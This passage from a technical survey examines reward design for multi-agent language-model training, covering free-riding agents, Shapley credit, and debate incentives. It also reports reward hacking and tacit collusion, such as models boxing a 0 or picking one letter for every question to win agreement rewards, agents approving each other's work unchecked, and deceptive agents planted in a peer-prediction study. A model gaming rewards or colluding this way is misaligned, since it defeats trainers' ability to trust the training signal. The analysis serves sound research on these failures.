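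When all three agents are right, difference rewards give no agent any reward, because removing any one of them would not change the vote. This does not push training in the wrong direction, because the amount subtracted is a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output. In the opening example, careful reasoning still gains the third agent 0.036, and a penalty of 0.05 for that reasoning still outweighs the gain, so the agent guesses.

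The signal does not become much clearer there either. If a tied vote counts as half a success, the trainer needs about 260 votes of each kind instead of 270. Most of the noise comes from the votes in which the agent is pivotal, and those remain. This is consistent with Ben-Gal and Tong, who saw no clear benefit from a similar signal in teams of three.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, closes the gap by considering smaller teams as well. It averages the difference an agent makes over every order in which the team could assemble:

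$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{earlier agents and } i) - v(\text{earlier agents})\big],$$

where $v$ is the result that a group would get on its own. If all three agents are right, whoever comes first raises the result from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing. Each is first in a third of the orders and receives 1/3. The shares always add up to the team's result.

The table lists the rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3, with a tie again worth one half.

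| Final answers | Team-answer | Difference | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A; A is right | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A, A, B; A is right | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, −0.17 |
| A, A, B; B is right | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.5 |

Shapley shares penalize a wrong agent even when the others outvote it, and reward a right agent even when it loses the vote. They also strengthen the incentive for effort. With two peers who are each right 90% of the time, going from 70% to 90% raises the third agent's expected share by 0.112, about three times the 0.036 it gains from the other two rewards. That is more than the improvement is worth to the team, so if the tokens needed for careful reasoning are worth between 0.036 and 0.112, the agent would use them when the developer would prefer to save them. The extra tokens may be worth spending to keep every agent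 competent.

Recounting votes takes little compute, but it misses what an agent contributed by persuading others. To measure that, the trainer would have to rerun the debate for every possible subgroup of agents, which means seven subgroups for a team of three and 31 for a team of five. *Who Deserves the Reward?* applies Shapley-based credit to teams that use external tools and reports an average improvement of 14% over other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks.

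*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley credit on four copies of Qwen3.5-4B that shared one policy. The copies searched software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other, and the team submitted every pair that any copy reported. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are contradictory, recall is the share of contradictory pairs that the team found, and F1 combines the two. The figures are percentages after 40 training steps.

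| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Team's F1, shared by all | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

Under the shared reward, these agents reported too much rather than becoming idle, because an agent with only false claims received the same reward as those that had found real contradictions. Shapley credit reduces an agent's reward for making a false claim and splits the reward between two agents that report the same finding. The agents trained on their own success more than doubled their F1 when tested alone, but as a team they did worse than untrained agents.

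With eight agents, the benefit nearly disappeared: F1 was 20.1% with Shapley credit and 19.5% without training. Splitting the reward for duplicates also suits a search better than a vote, because agents independently reaching the same answer make the majority reliable.

### A reward from the economics of public goods

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games, in which people pay individually for something that everyone shares. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, adapt one to language models that work in sequence, each reading earlier responses before writing its own. Their method, MAC-SPGG, gives agent $i$ the reward

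$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\,\mathbf{1}[C < B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the deduction for the agent's effort, $c_i$ the quality of its own response, $C$ the quality of the team's final response and $B$ the quality needed for success. There are $n$ agents, and $\rho$ sets the size of the shared return, $P$ the size of the penalty for failure and $\gamma$ the size of a bonus for contributing well to a successful team.

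Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans from which no agent would gain by deviating at any stage. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team succeeds. But the result depends heavily on the conditions, one of which requires $\rho/n$ to exceed the cost of another unit of quality. With three agents and $\rho = 6$, each unit added to the team's result returns 2 to the agent that provides it. If the unit costs less than 2, the agent already has a reason to contribute, even without a bonus. An ordinary public-goods game has a free-rider problem only when $\rho/n$ is below the cost.

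The theorem also assumes that every response has some minimum quality above zero, so it partly assumes that contributions are positive. Because $C$ is the quality of the last agent's response, an earlier agent's effort raises the shared return only if later agents use its work.

The experiments used reinforcement learning to train small networks that set how each model generates its response. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, each seeing only the response before its own, the mechanism raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on MMLU and from 77% to 94% on GSM8K. A single Qwen3-8B prompted with a few worked examples scored 67% on MMLU and 92% on GSM8K, so most of the GSM8K gain recovered accuracy lost by running the models in sequence without training. The experiments compared results with and without the whole mechanism and did not measure each agent's contribution, so they provide no direct evidence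 that the bonus stopped free-riding.

The order of the models also had a large effect. A mixed team's accuracy on GSM8K was between 61% and 72% when the smallest model came last, and at least 90% in every other order. The last agent gives the final answer, and rewarding effort cannot compensate if that agent is too weak to use what it reads.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot avoided the problem of dividing credit when it trained Kimi K2.5 to work as a team of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treats their responses as information from the environment, like web search results. The Kimi Team say they chose this design because credit is ambiguous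 and training all the agents together is unstable.

Frozen sub-agents cannot learn to be lazy, but the orchestrator can still misuse them. It may do all the work itself, which the Kimi Team call "serial collapse". ReMA's planner did something similar. The bonus for working in parallel counteracts this but encourages "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, so a second bonus rewards finished subtasks. Trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish, so Moonshot had good reason to phase out both bonuses and leave only the reward for the result.

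A limit on time also discourages pointless delegation. The Kimi Team count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 steps. Dividing the same work into 7, 7 and 6 reduces the count to 8, while adding a sub-agent that does nothing useful saves no time. On broad searches, the team achieved an F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, a later version with up to 300 sub-agents uses the same training method.

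Freezing the sub-agents prevents them from learning to do their part better. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) adds that if the developer later uses the updated model in both roles, the orchestrator will be working with sub-agents it never trained with. The paper proposes training both roles together. A judge assesses whether each sub-agent's report was relevant and well supported, regardless of the team's final result, and gives zero credit when the contribution is unclear. An idle sub-agent then earns nothing from its teammates' success, as long as the judge can recognise a useful report.

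## Tacit collusion on an easy answer

A lazy agent can earn a team-answer reward only if another agent solves the problem. But with an agreement reward, all the agents earn the full reward if they give the same answer, even if none of them has used the question.

### A game with too many equilibria

Suppose two agents answer questions with two options, A and B, without seeing each other's answers, and each earns 1 when the answers match. Each option is right half the time. Each agent sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If both report their signals honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

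$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

If both always say A, they match every time.

A consensus reward creates a coordination game in which any shared list of answers is an equilibrium. If agent 2 is going to say A, agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for saying A and 0 for saying B, whichever is correct. For 100 two-choice questions, there are $2^{100}$ such lists. All of them earn the maximum reward, but only one is entirely correct, and the agents aren't accurate enough to find it, whereas they can follow "always say A" without knowing anything about the questions.

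Honest reporting is also an equilibrium when the two options are equally common. An agent that switches to "always A" while its partner stays honest matches only 50% of the time. But suppose each agent says A out of habit on a random share $x$ of the questions and is honest on the rest. They then match with probability

$$x^2 + x(1-x) + 0.68\,(1-x)^2 = 0.68 - 0.36x + 0.68x^2.$$

This falls until $x$ reaches 26% and then rises to 1. The reward discourages a habit until it becomes common and then encourages it, so training could look healthy for a long time before the habit spreads.

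The tipping point is lower on hard problems. If answers are open-ended and wrong answers never match, agents that are right 80% of the time match on 64% of questions. Answering 0 then earns more reward than trying to solve the problem once the other agent answers 0 39% of the time. For agents that are right 20% of the time, the tipping point is 4%. A habit of answering 0 could therefore develop on problems the model can't solve and spread through the shared weights to problems it can.

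Honesty can also stop being an equilibrium. If A is the right answer to 90% of the questions, an agent whose signal is B should still say A, because its honest partner will say A with probability 62%.

### The same problem with human raters

A company that pays thousands of people to label images, or an online course whose students grade one another, cannot check most of the work. One option is to reward raters for agreeing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) uses the term output agreement for this scheme, in which a rater's score is the share of questions on which they match another rater. Like language models rewarded for consensus, the raters can score well by settling on an easy answer.

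Peer prediction is the study of how to pay for honest reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 with a scheme that pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this scheme was the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification.

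*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites work on two such schemes in which always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are also equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honesty. These equilibria are uninformative because the reports don't depend on the thing being rated. Another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to forecast how others will answer. It makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but this is guaranteed only with a very large number of raters per question. In a later version for small groups, giving the same report every time earns the maximum reward.

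### Subtracting agreement across different questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh's repair uses the fact that raters answer many questions. Agents who always say A agree on the same question, but they also agree across different questions, where honest agents would match only by chance. Let $a_i(j)$ be agent $i$'s answer to question $j$, and let $k$ and $l$ be two other questions. Agent 1 receives

$$R_1 = \mathbf{1}[a_1(j) = a_2(j)] - \mathbf{1}[a_1(k) = a_2(l)].$$

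If both agents always say A, each gets a reward of $1 - 1 = 0$. If they toss coins, even biased ones, the two terms are equal on average, so the expected reward is also zero. If both report their signals honestly, they match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across questions, so each has an expected reward of 0.18. If only one agent is honest, the other's expected reward drops to zero if it always says A, and to −0.18 if it reports the opposite of its signal.

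More generally, if both agents are right with probability $p$ and A is the right answer to a share $\pi$ of the questions, honesty earns

$$2\,(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

(The paper's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If A is right 90% of the time, honest answers earn only 0.065, but that is still more than always answering A earns.

The subtraction also removes the tipping point. If each agent answers A by habit on a random share $x$ of the questions, the reward becomes $0.18\,(1-x)^2$, which keeps falling as $x$ rises from 0 to 1.

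| Share answered A by habit | Plain agreement | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| 25% | 0.633 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.670 | 0.045 |
| 75% | 0.793 | 0.011 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and then reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if agents differ in accuracy or use different strategies for different questions. Since answering without effort earns nothing on average, the designer can make effort worthwhile by scaling up the payment.

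In one other equilibrium, both agents swap A and B throughout and also earn 0.18 each. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by adding a small chance that each question has a trusted rater, who is honest and right more than half the time. Careful, honest work is then essentially the only equilibrium, even if the program can't identify the trusted rater. In training, a few gold answers might serve the same purpose.

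The proof covers questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to questions with any finite number of answers, using a mechanism called Correlated Agreement. It counts two answers as matching if they occur together on the same question more often than by chance. The guarantee is weaker, because agents may lose nothing by swapping answers that the mechanism treats as equivalent. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the mechanism needs only two participants and two tasks, but the designer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated.

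### Why copies of one model break the guarantee

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters' observations are related only through the truth, but copies of a model also share mistakes. At the average error correlation of 0.78 that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, two copies that are each right 80% of the time match on 93% of two-option questions and earn 0.43 after the subtraction. Two copies that are right only half the time still match on 89% and earn 0.39, while independent agents with that accuracy would earn nothing. Nearly all of the reward therefore comes from the copies' similarity, and raising their accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 0.04.

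Copies can also share a rule that depends on the question but is unrelated to its answer. Suppose both say A when the question has an even number of words and B when it has an odd number. They always match on the same question and half the time across different questions, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times the reward for honesty. The subtraction removes the reward for giving the same answer everywhere, but not the reward for following a simple rule whose output varies from question to question.

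Two further assumptions fail. The theory requires each rater to be right at least half the time, but a model with a misconception is right less often than that. It also assumes that raters cannot coordinate because they do not know who else is rating the same item. Copies of a model can coordinate without knowing this, because they follow the same policy. In a debate, agents read one another's answers after the first round, so a program that used this reward would have to apply it only to the first answers.

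The crudest shortcut is to give the same answer to every question. A trainer may be able to discourage this by rewarding each answer for its share of the other responses to the same question, minus its share of the responses to different questions. If every response were 0, the two shares would cancel and the reward would be zero. On mathematics problems, a right answer such as 595 seldom recurs elsewhere, so it would keep almost all of its reward. But repeating the last number in the problem would also earn nearly the full reward. The majority reward in TTRL does not include this subtraction.

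### One letter for every question

Hwang and Hwang tested the agreement reward in a setting close to the two-agent game. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro with a single letter each and no reasoning. At each training step, it answered each of 32 questions 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the other 15 answers to that question that matched it.

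Ten runs started from a version of the model that gave all ten letters nearly equal probability, and all ten collapsed despite some exploration. In nine runs, the most likely letter ended up the same for all 64 questions, and in the tenth it was the same for 92% of them. When Hwang and Hwang used the majority reward and gradually reduced exploration, the model again ended on the same letter for every question. Accuracy was 12%, about what guessing would give.

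The starting point made this outcome more likely. The letters started with nearly equal probabilities, but the same letter was already slightly ahead on 70% of the questions. Another version, which Hwang and Hwang trained separately to collapse without exploration, covered nine of the ten letters. A model that begins with a distinct preference for each question may settle on those preferences. If its preferences are weak, a slight general bias toward one letter can determine its answer to every question. On some questions, the leading letter changed after collapse, which cannot happen in the single-question theory.

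### A zero in the answer box

Models that write out their reasoning can find the same shortcut without losing the ability to solve the problem. *Co-rewarding* gives an example in which the model has to write

$$3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms and find $m+n$. After training with the majority reward, the model correctly derives $109/33$ and adds the two numbers to get 142. It then writes that the value is 0, and puts 0 in the box from which the program reads its answer.

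*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-reward training on science questions. In two examples, the model must find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water and the top speed of a wheel under friction. Its reasoning contains the correct answers, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but the model boxes 0 both times and earns the full reward.

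The reasoning can survive because the reward depends only on the boxed answer. A response with sound reasoning and a boxed 0 gets the same reward as one with nonsense and a boxed 0. Once every response to a question contains a boxed 0, all the advantages are zero and the agreement reward has no further effect. The reward doesn't preserve the reasoning either, and the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer. The three examples with intact reasoning are illustrations, so they don't show how often the reasoning remained correct.

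The reward curve does not show any of this. In *Co-rewarding*, majority training quickly reached the highest reward of the methods compared, while the accuracy of its majority answers rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

### Making the shortcut harder to reach

*Co-rewarding* proposes two changes to the majority reward. The first uses another model to rephrase each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the target for the other. The second takes the target from a teacher whose weights are a slowly changing average of the model's own past weights. A third method combines the two.

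Answering 0 to everything remains an equilibrium under all three. A model can answer 0 to both versions of a question, and the teacher eventually learns whatever the student does. The slow teacher delays this, because it still gives its old answers when the student suddenly starts answering 0, so the student gets no reward for the change at first. Early in training, the teacher keeps about 99% of its weights at each step, and the student's weights take about 70 steps to make up half of the teacher. Near the end, the teacher keeps 99.99%, and this takes about 6,900 steps.

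The results fit this account. Training with rephrased questions was stable on the MATH training set but collapsed on 14,000 problems from DAPO. Training with the slow teacher was stable on both. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the DAPO problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Majority reward | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
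| Rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| Gold answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

A model that boxed 0 every time would score close to zero, so the majority row presumably comes from before the full collapse. Gold answers beat the slow teacher by 4 to 6 points on three benchmarks and lose to it on the fourth, GSM8K. The GSM8K scores are a poor guide to reasoning here, because the untrained model solves only 26% of those problems but 71% of the much harder competition problems in MATH-500, which suggests trouble with the answer format.

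Rephrasing may also matter less than *Co-rewarding* suggests. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the original and rephrased MATH questions, scored 80.2% on MATH-500 with an ordinary majority reward and 81.2% when answers to each version supplied the target for the other.

### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to language models directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score whole written responses, so two responses don't have to match. A small model, the expert, estimates how probable one agent's response $a_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another agent's response $a_s$. The second agent earns

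$$\log \Pr(a_t \mid a_s) - \log \Pr(a_t).$$

As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, the subtracted term removes whatever the expert could have predicted anyway. If the expert already predicts that everyone will answer 0, reading one more 0 doesn't change its prediction, so the reward is zero. But an expert that doesn't expect this might raise its estimated probability of a 0 from 1% to 50% after reading one, which gives a reward of $\ln 50 = 3.9$. The main theorem therefore assumes that the agents and the expert share prior beliefs about how everyone will answer. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are many varied agents and experts, though honesty is then only approximately the best strategy.

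In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used an expert with 135 million parameters to score responses from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive. DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters.

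Qiu and colleagues see this as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. The test was mild because they collected the pairs before training, so the model could not try new responses and learn which ones the expert overrated. The majority reward also looks good in short runs.

How well the score tracked correctness depended heavily on the expert and the subject. Across individual responses, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need some gold answers to choose an expert, which Qiu and colleagues recommend.

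The theorems cover an agent that deceives alone and leave collusion as an open problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and one deceptive agent among four, the honest agents scored higher. Once two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive agents scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest agents still scored higher when the team was evenly split, but results were mixed with three deceivers. This matters for copies that learn together, because a new habit appears in all of them at once and soon becomes the majority behaviour.

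### Whether "collusion" is the right word

The models that settled on one answer did not have to plan it. In the letter test, the 16 answers to a question came from separate samples that could not read one another. Training made whichever letter was already ahead more likely, and the shared weights retained the effect of each vote, so the answers could converge without communication between samples. This process works whether or not the model represents the other samples.

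The word "collusion" is a poor fit here because it ordinarily implies several parties, and 16 samples from one policy are arguably a single party. Dasgupta and Ghosh distinguish "blind agreement", which their payment removes, from collusion between raters who know each other, which they assume does not happen. *Co-rewarding* and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* both describe answering with a boxed zero as reward hacking. Calling it collusion could also lead a developer to search transcripts for secret messages that don't exist.

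In the term's defense, economists use "tacit collusion" for firms that keep prices high without any agreement, so it doesn't imply communication. Unlike "reward hacking", it also conveys that the shortcut earns reward only if the other agents take it too. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "collusion" without requiring any intent to deceive. Its agents came to approve each other's work without checking it when feedback mostly rewarded approval, and they largely stopped when training rewarded evidence instead.

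"Tacit collusion" is a fair description of what separately trained agents do, because each agent's behaviour is rewarded only as long as the others keep to theirs. "Blind agreement" is more accurate for many samples from one model.

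## Rewards for changing an answer in the right direction

A developer who can check answers can reward agents for correcting themselves, resisting a wrong majority or moving their peers toward the right answer, instead of rewarding agreement. The developer can also leave the debaters unchanged and train a separate program to decide whose responses each one reads.

### Scoring an answer by what follows it

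MAPoRL, the method of Park and colleagues, first trains a verifier. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,463 GSM8K questions, and the researchers kept 20 right and 20 wrong ones per question, generating more where necessary. The verifier learned from these to predict, at each token, whether a solution would end in the right answer. It correctly classified 91% of solutions on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another.

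Let $v_{i,t}$ be the verifier's score for agent $i$'s answer in round $t$, and $\bar v_t$ the team's average score in that round. The agent's reward for the answer is

$$R_{i,t} = \frac{v_{i,t} + \gamma\,\bar v_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\,\bar v_T}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rounds count. Suppose one agent is right, its two peers are wrong, and one revision remains. With $\gamma = 1$ and a verifier that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the agent's first answer earns 0.67 if nobody changes position, 0.83 if one peer joins it and 1 if both do. Its revised answer then earns 1 if it is still right and 0 if it has given in, however the vote turns out.

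The paper's list of settings mentions a simpler variant that averages only the agent's own scores, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

### A partner that does not adapt

Park and colleagues argue that agents have to learn together, and they illustrate this with a game. Two agents play two turns. Working independently earns 0.6 per turn, while contributing a half-finished idea earns only 0.3. If both contribute in the first turn, they solve the problem and each earns 1 in the second. (The paper's description requires only one contribution, but its proof requires both.)

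Two independent turns earn 1.2, and successful collaboration earns 1.3. An agent that contributes alone gets $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$. If its partner contributes with a fixed probability $\pi$, collaborating is worthwhile when

$$0.9 + 0.4\,\pi \ge 1.2,$$

or when $\pi$ is at least 75%. Training against a partner that contributes 60% of the time would therefore teach the agent to work alone, although both would do better by collaborating.

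Joint learning doesn't necessarily solve this, because working independently is also an equilibrium. Park and colleagues prove that two learners with a small, vanishing preference for randomness settle on collaboration if the reward for solving the problem exceeds three times the independent reward minus twice the contribution reward. (The main text swaps the last two quantities, but the proof has them in this order.) Here the threshold is $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$, which is more than the actual reward of 1, so the learners would settle on working independently. Raising the reward for success to 1.3 would change the outcome. The two-turn game therefore supports extra incentives more than it supports joint training.

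The paper's simulations of 10 and 20 turns support joint training more clearly. A learner tended to avoid collaboration when its partners contributed at fixed rates of 50% to 70%. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. But a real debating partner with frozen weights still responds to what it reads. None of the language-model experiments trains one agent against a frozen partner, so they don't test the paper's claim that training agents individually is insufficient.

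### Better debates from the same first answers

For the main experiments, Park and colleagues trained two agents based on Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and tested teams of three. They trained only the revisions. Without discussion, the original model solved 60.9% of GSM8K problems, the model trained for the second turn 60.4% and the one trained for the third turn 61.1%. On ANLI the figures were 45.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. Since these scores are nearly the same, any improvement in debates must come from how the agents use earlier responses.

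The improvement carried over between subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the team's vote, in percent.

| Training and test | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ANLI, tested on GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Trained on GSM8K, tested on ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

About the third turn on GSM8K, 3.7 points of the 8.0-point difference come from avoiding the untrained team's decline, and the other 4.3 come from improving on the first vote.

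However, from the second turn on, each agent's prompt includes the verifier's score for every answer and a note that the scores are generally reliable. An agent could do well by adopting the highest-scoring answer without judging any argument. This habit would also transfer easily to other subjects, since a score means the same thing in all of them. Park and colleagues report no debate with the scores hidden.

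In one of their examples, the agents do more than copy. A serum adds an arm every three days and a leg every five, and the agents must count the new limbs after 15 days. Their first answers are 2, 12 and 4, all with scores below 0.2, though two of the solutions correctly find five arms and three legs. After reading these solutions, all three trained agents add the two numbers and answer 8. The low scores may have prompted them to reconsider but didn't contain the answer.

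Imitating good debates made the model less accurate. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with the untrained model, kept 1,280 high-scoring ones that ended in a correct majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. GSM8K accuracy fell by 11.1 points in the second turn and 11.4 in the third. They suggest this method may need far more examples. Another possible reason is that many successful debates start with correct answers and so contain few corrections to imitate.

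### A bonus for leaving a wrong majority

Park and colleagues also tried incentives for specific changes. The revision incentive depends on whether the majority of the other agents was right before the change:

| Change in the agent's answer | Majority was right | Majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | $+\alpha_1$ | $+\alpha_0$ |
| Right to wrong | $-\alpha_1$ | $-\alpha_0$ |

The influence incentive rewards an agent when the majority changes from wrong to right after its answer, and penalises it for the opposite change. Its size is $\beta_1$ if the agent's own answer was right and $\beta_0$ if it was wrong. The idea behind $\beta_0$ is that a wrong answer can contain something useful. Unlike a difference reward, the influence incentive applies whether or not the agent caused the change.

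The experiments set one incentive at a time to 2, twice the verifier's highest score. In the paper's results, the labels of the two difference columns are swapped. The table below shows the differences recomputed from the raw frequencies, in percent.

| Incentive | Majority right: wrong to right | Majority right: right to wrong | Difference | Majority wrong: wrong to right | Majority wrong: right to wrong | Difference |
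|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.86 | 5.29 | 17.57 | 12.44 | 5.63 | 6.81 |
| $\alpha_1 = 2$ | 21.94 | 2.70 | 19.24 | 12.59 | 5.21 | 7.38 |
| $\alpha_0 = 2$ | 22.72 | 5.00 | 17.72 | 12.41 | 5.63 | 6.78 |

The bonus for escaping or resisting a wrong majority had no effect on either behaviour. Park and colleagues report a 2.57% improvement, but only because they list the starting difference as 6.61 instead of 6.81. The incentive tied to right majorities did help, because agents that already agreed with a right majority abandoned it about half as often. Agents did not join right majorities more often. Overall, the incentives mostly protected right answers that already had support, and at best slightly increased resistance to wrong majorities.

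The influence results need a similar correction. The paper credits $\beta_0$ with a 17.2% improvement in constructive influence by agents that were wrong, but that figure belongs to agents that were right. After a wrong answer, the majority changed from right to wrong in 4.53% of cases without the incentive and 3.60% with it. Changes from wrong to right also became rarer, falling from 2.26% to 1.61%. The incentive thus made majorities steadier without producing more of the recoveries it was meant to encourage. Setting $\beta_1$ to 2 raised the difference for agents that were right only from 1.51 to 1.61 points. (This assumes that a frequency printed as 0.0686 should be 0.0069, which is what the paper's own subtraction requires.)

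Using $\beta_0$ alone is also risky because an agent could gain from being wrong. If its peers are wrong but about to correct themselves, the agent gets the bonus of 2 for a wrong answer and no bonus for a right one.

### Practising on one's own disagreements

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), which Liu and colleagues proposed in January 2026, trains one model instead of a team. In each training step:

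1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and each earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. The program selects two of them. One version picks at random. The other takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order.
3. The model sees one response as its own earlier turn and the other as another agent's solution. The prompt asks it to list the conflicts, find the mistakes, and then switch or defend its answer.
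4. It writes four or eight new responses, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way.

The program compares each new response only with others that follow the same pair, so an easy question or a good first answer gives none of them an advantage. The update depends on how each response handled the disagreement. The prompt also omits how many of the eight responses gave each answer. During training, a rare right answer therefore appears with only one opposing response, and the model cannot learn to choose an answer by counting how many responses gave it.

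Liu and colleagues compared SDRL, using the most common answers, with ordinary training on gold answers. Five copies debated for one round. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Ordinary: vote | Ordinary: debate | SDRL: vote | SDRL: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
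| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

The trained models improved both before and during debate. Extra computation does not explain the result, since the 4B model reached 55.8% after debate with 125 steps of SDRL, compared with 52.9% after 200 steps of ordinary training. But the averages give a 30-problem AIME exam the same weight as the 500-problem MATH-500. On MATH-500, debate still lowered the SDRL-trained 4B team's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9%.

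SDRL also weakens Park and colleagues' case for training a whole team. Its models became better debaters even though training never runs a full debate or rewards a first answer for its effect on others. However, the model's debating partner does keep changing during training, because each pair comes from the current model.

Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 9.4% of the 4B model's answers changed from wrong to right, compared with 5.3% after ordinary training, and 2.2% changed from right to wrong, compared with 3.3%. On AIME 2024, where the majority is usually wrong, wrong-to-right changes rose from 4.7% to 10.7%. Agents that merely followed the majority more often would probably not show both improvements there. However, the study does not split the counts by whether the majority was right, and it has no control in which the agents revise alone.

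A language model also graded the agents' critiques. The average score rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9, mostly because the critiques became more specific and engaged more with the other responses. On AIME 2024, the critiques' score for correctness hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.47 out of 3, so many of the corrections there may have come from solving the problem again without finding the peer's mistake.

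An agent may be swayed by the length of other agents' responses as well as by how many agents disagree with it. In an example from MATH-500, the task is to simplify $(-k+4)+(-2+3k)$, which gives $2k+2$. One agent invents a further question about the coefficient of $k$ and answers 2. Two rounds later, an agent that first gave the right answer is also answering the invented question. In this case study, wrong first responses averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong solutions dominate what the agents read.

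### Training who listens to whom

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, August 2026) introduces DEAR, a method that keeps the language models frozen and trains two small controllers to run a debate between three agents. One controller decides which peers each agent reads, and the other sets each agent's temperature and a related sampling setting. Both receive the same reward at the end if the group's answer is correct, and neither is rewarded for agreement among the agents.

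The controllers use the agents' identities and a text encoder's measurements of how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, rather than the arguments themselves. They therefore cannot always distinguish a dissenting agent that is right from one that is wrong.

Even so, Wu and colleagues found improvements in both directions with Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often, in percent, an agent in the minority switched to the majority answer in the next round.

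| Minority and majority | Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-C | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right minority, wrong majority | Ordinary debate | 43.3 | 51.4 | 22.5 | 41.7 |
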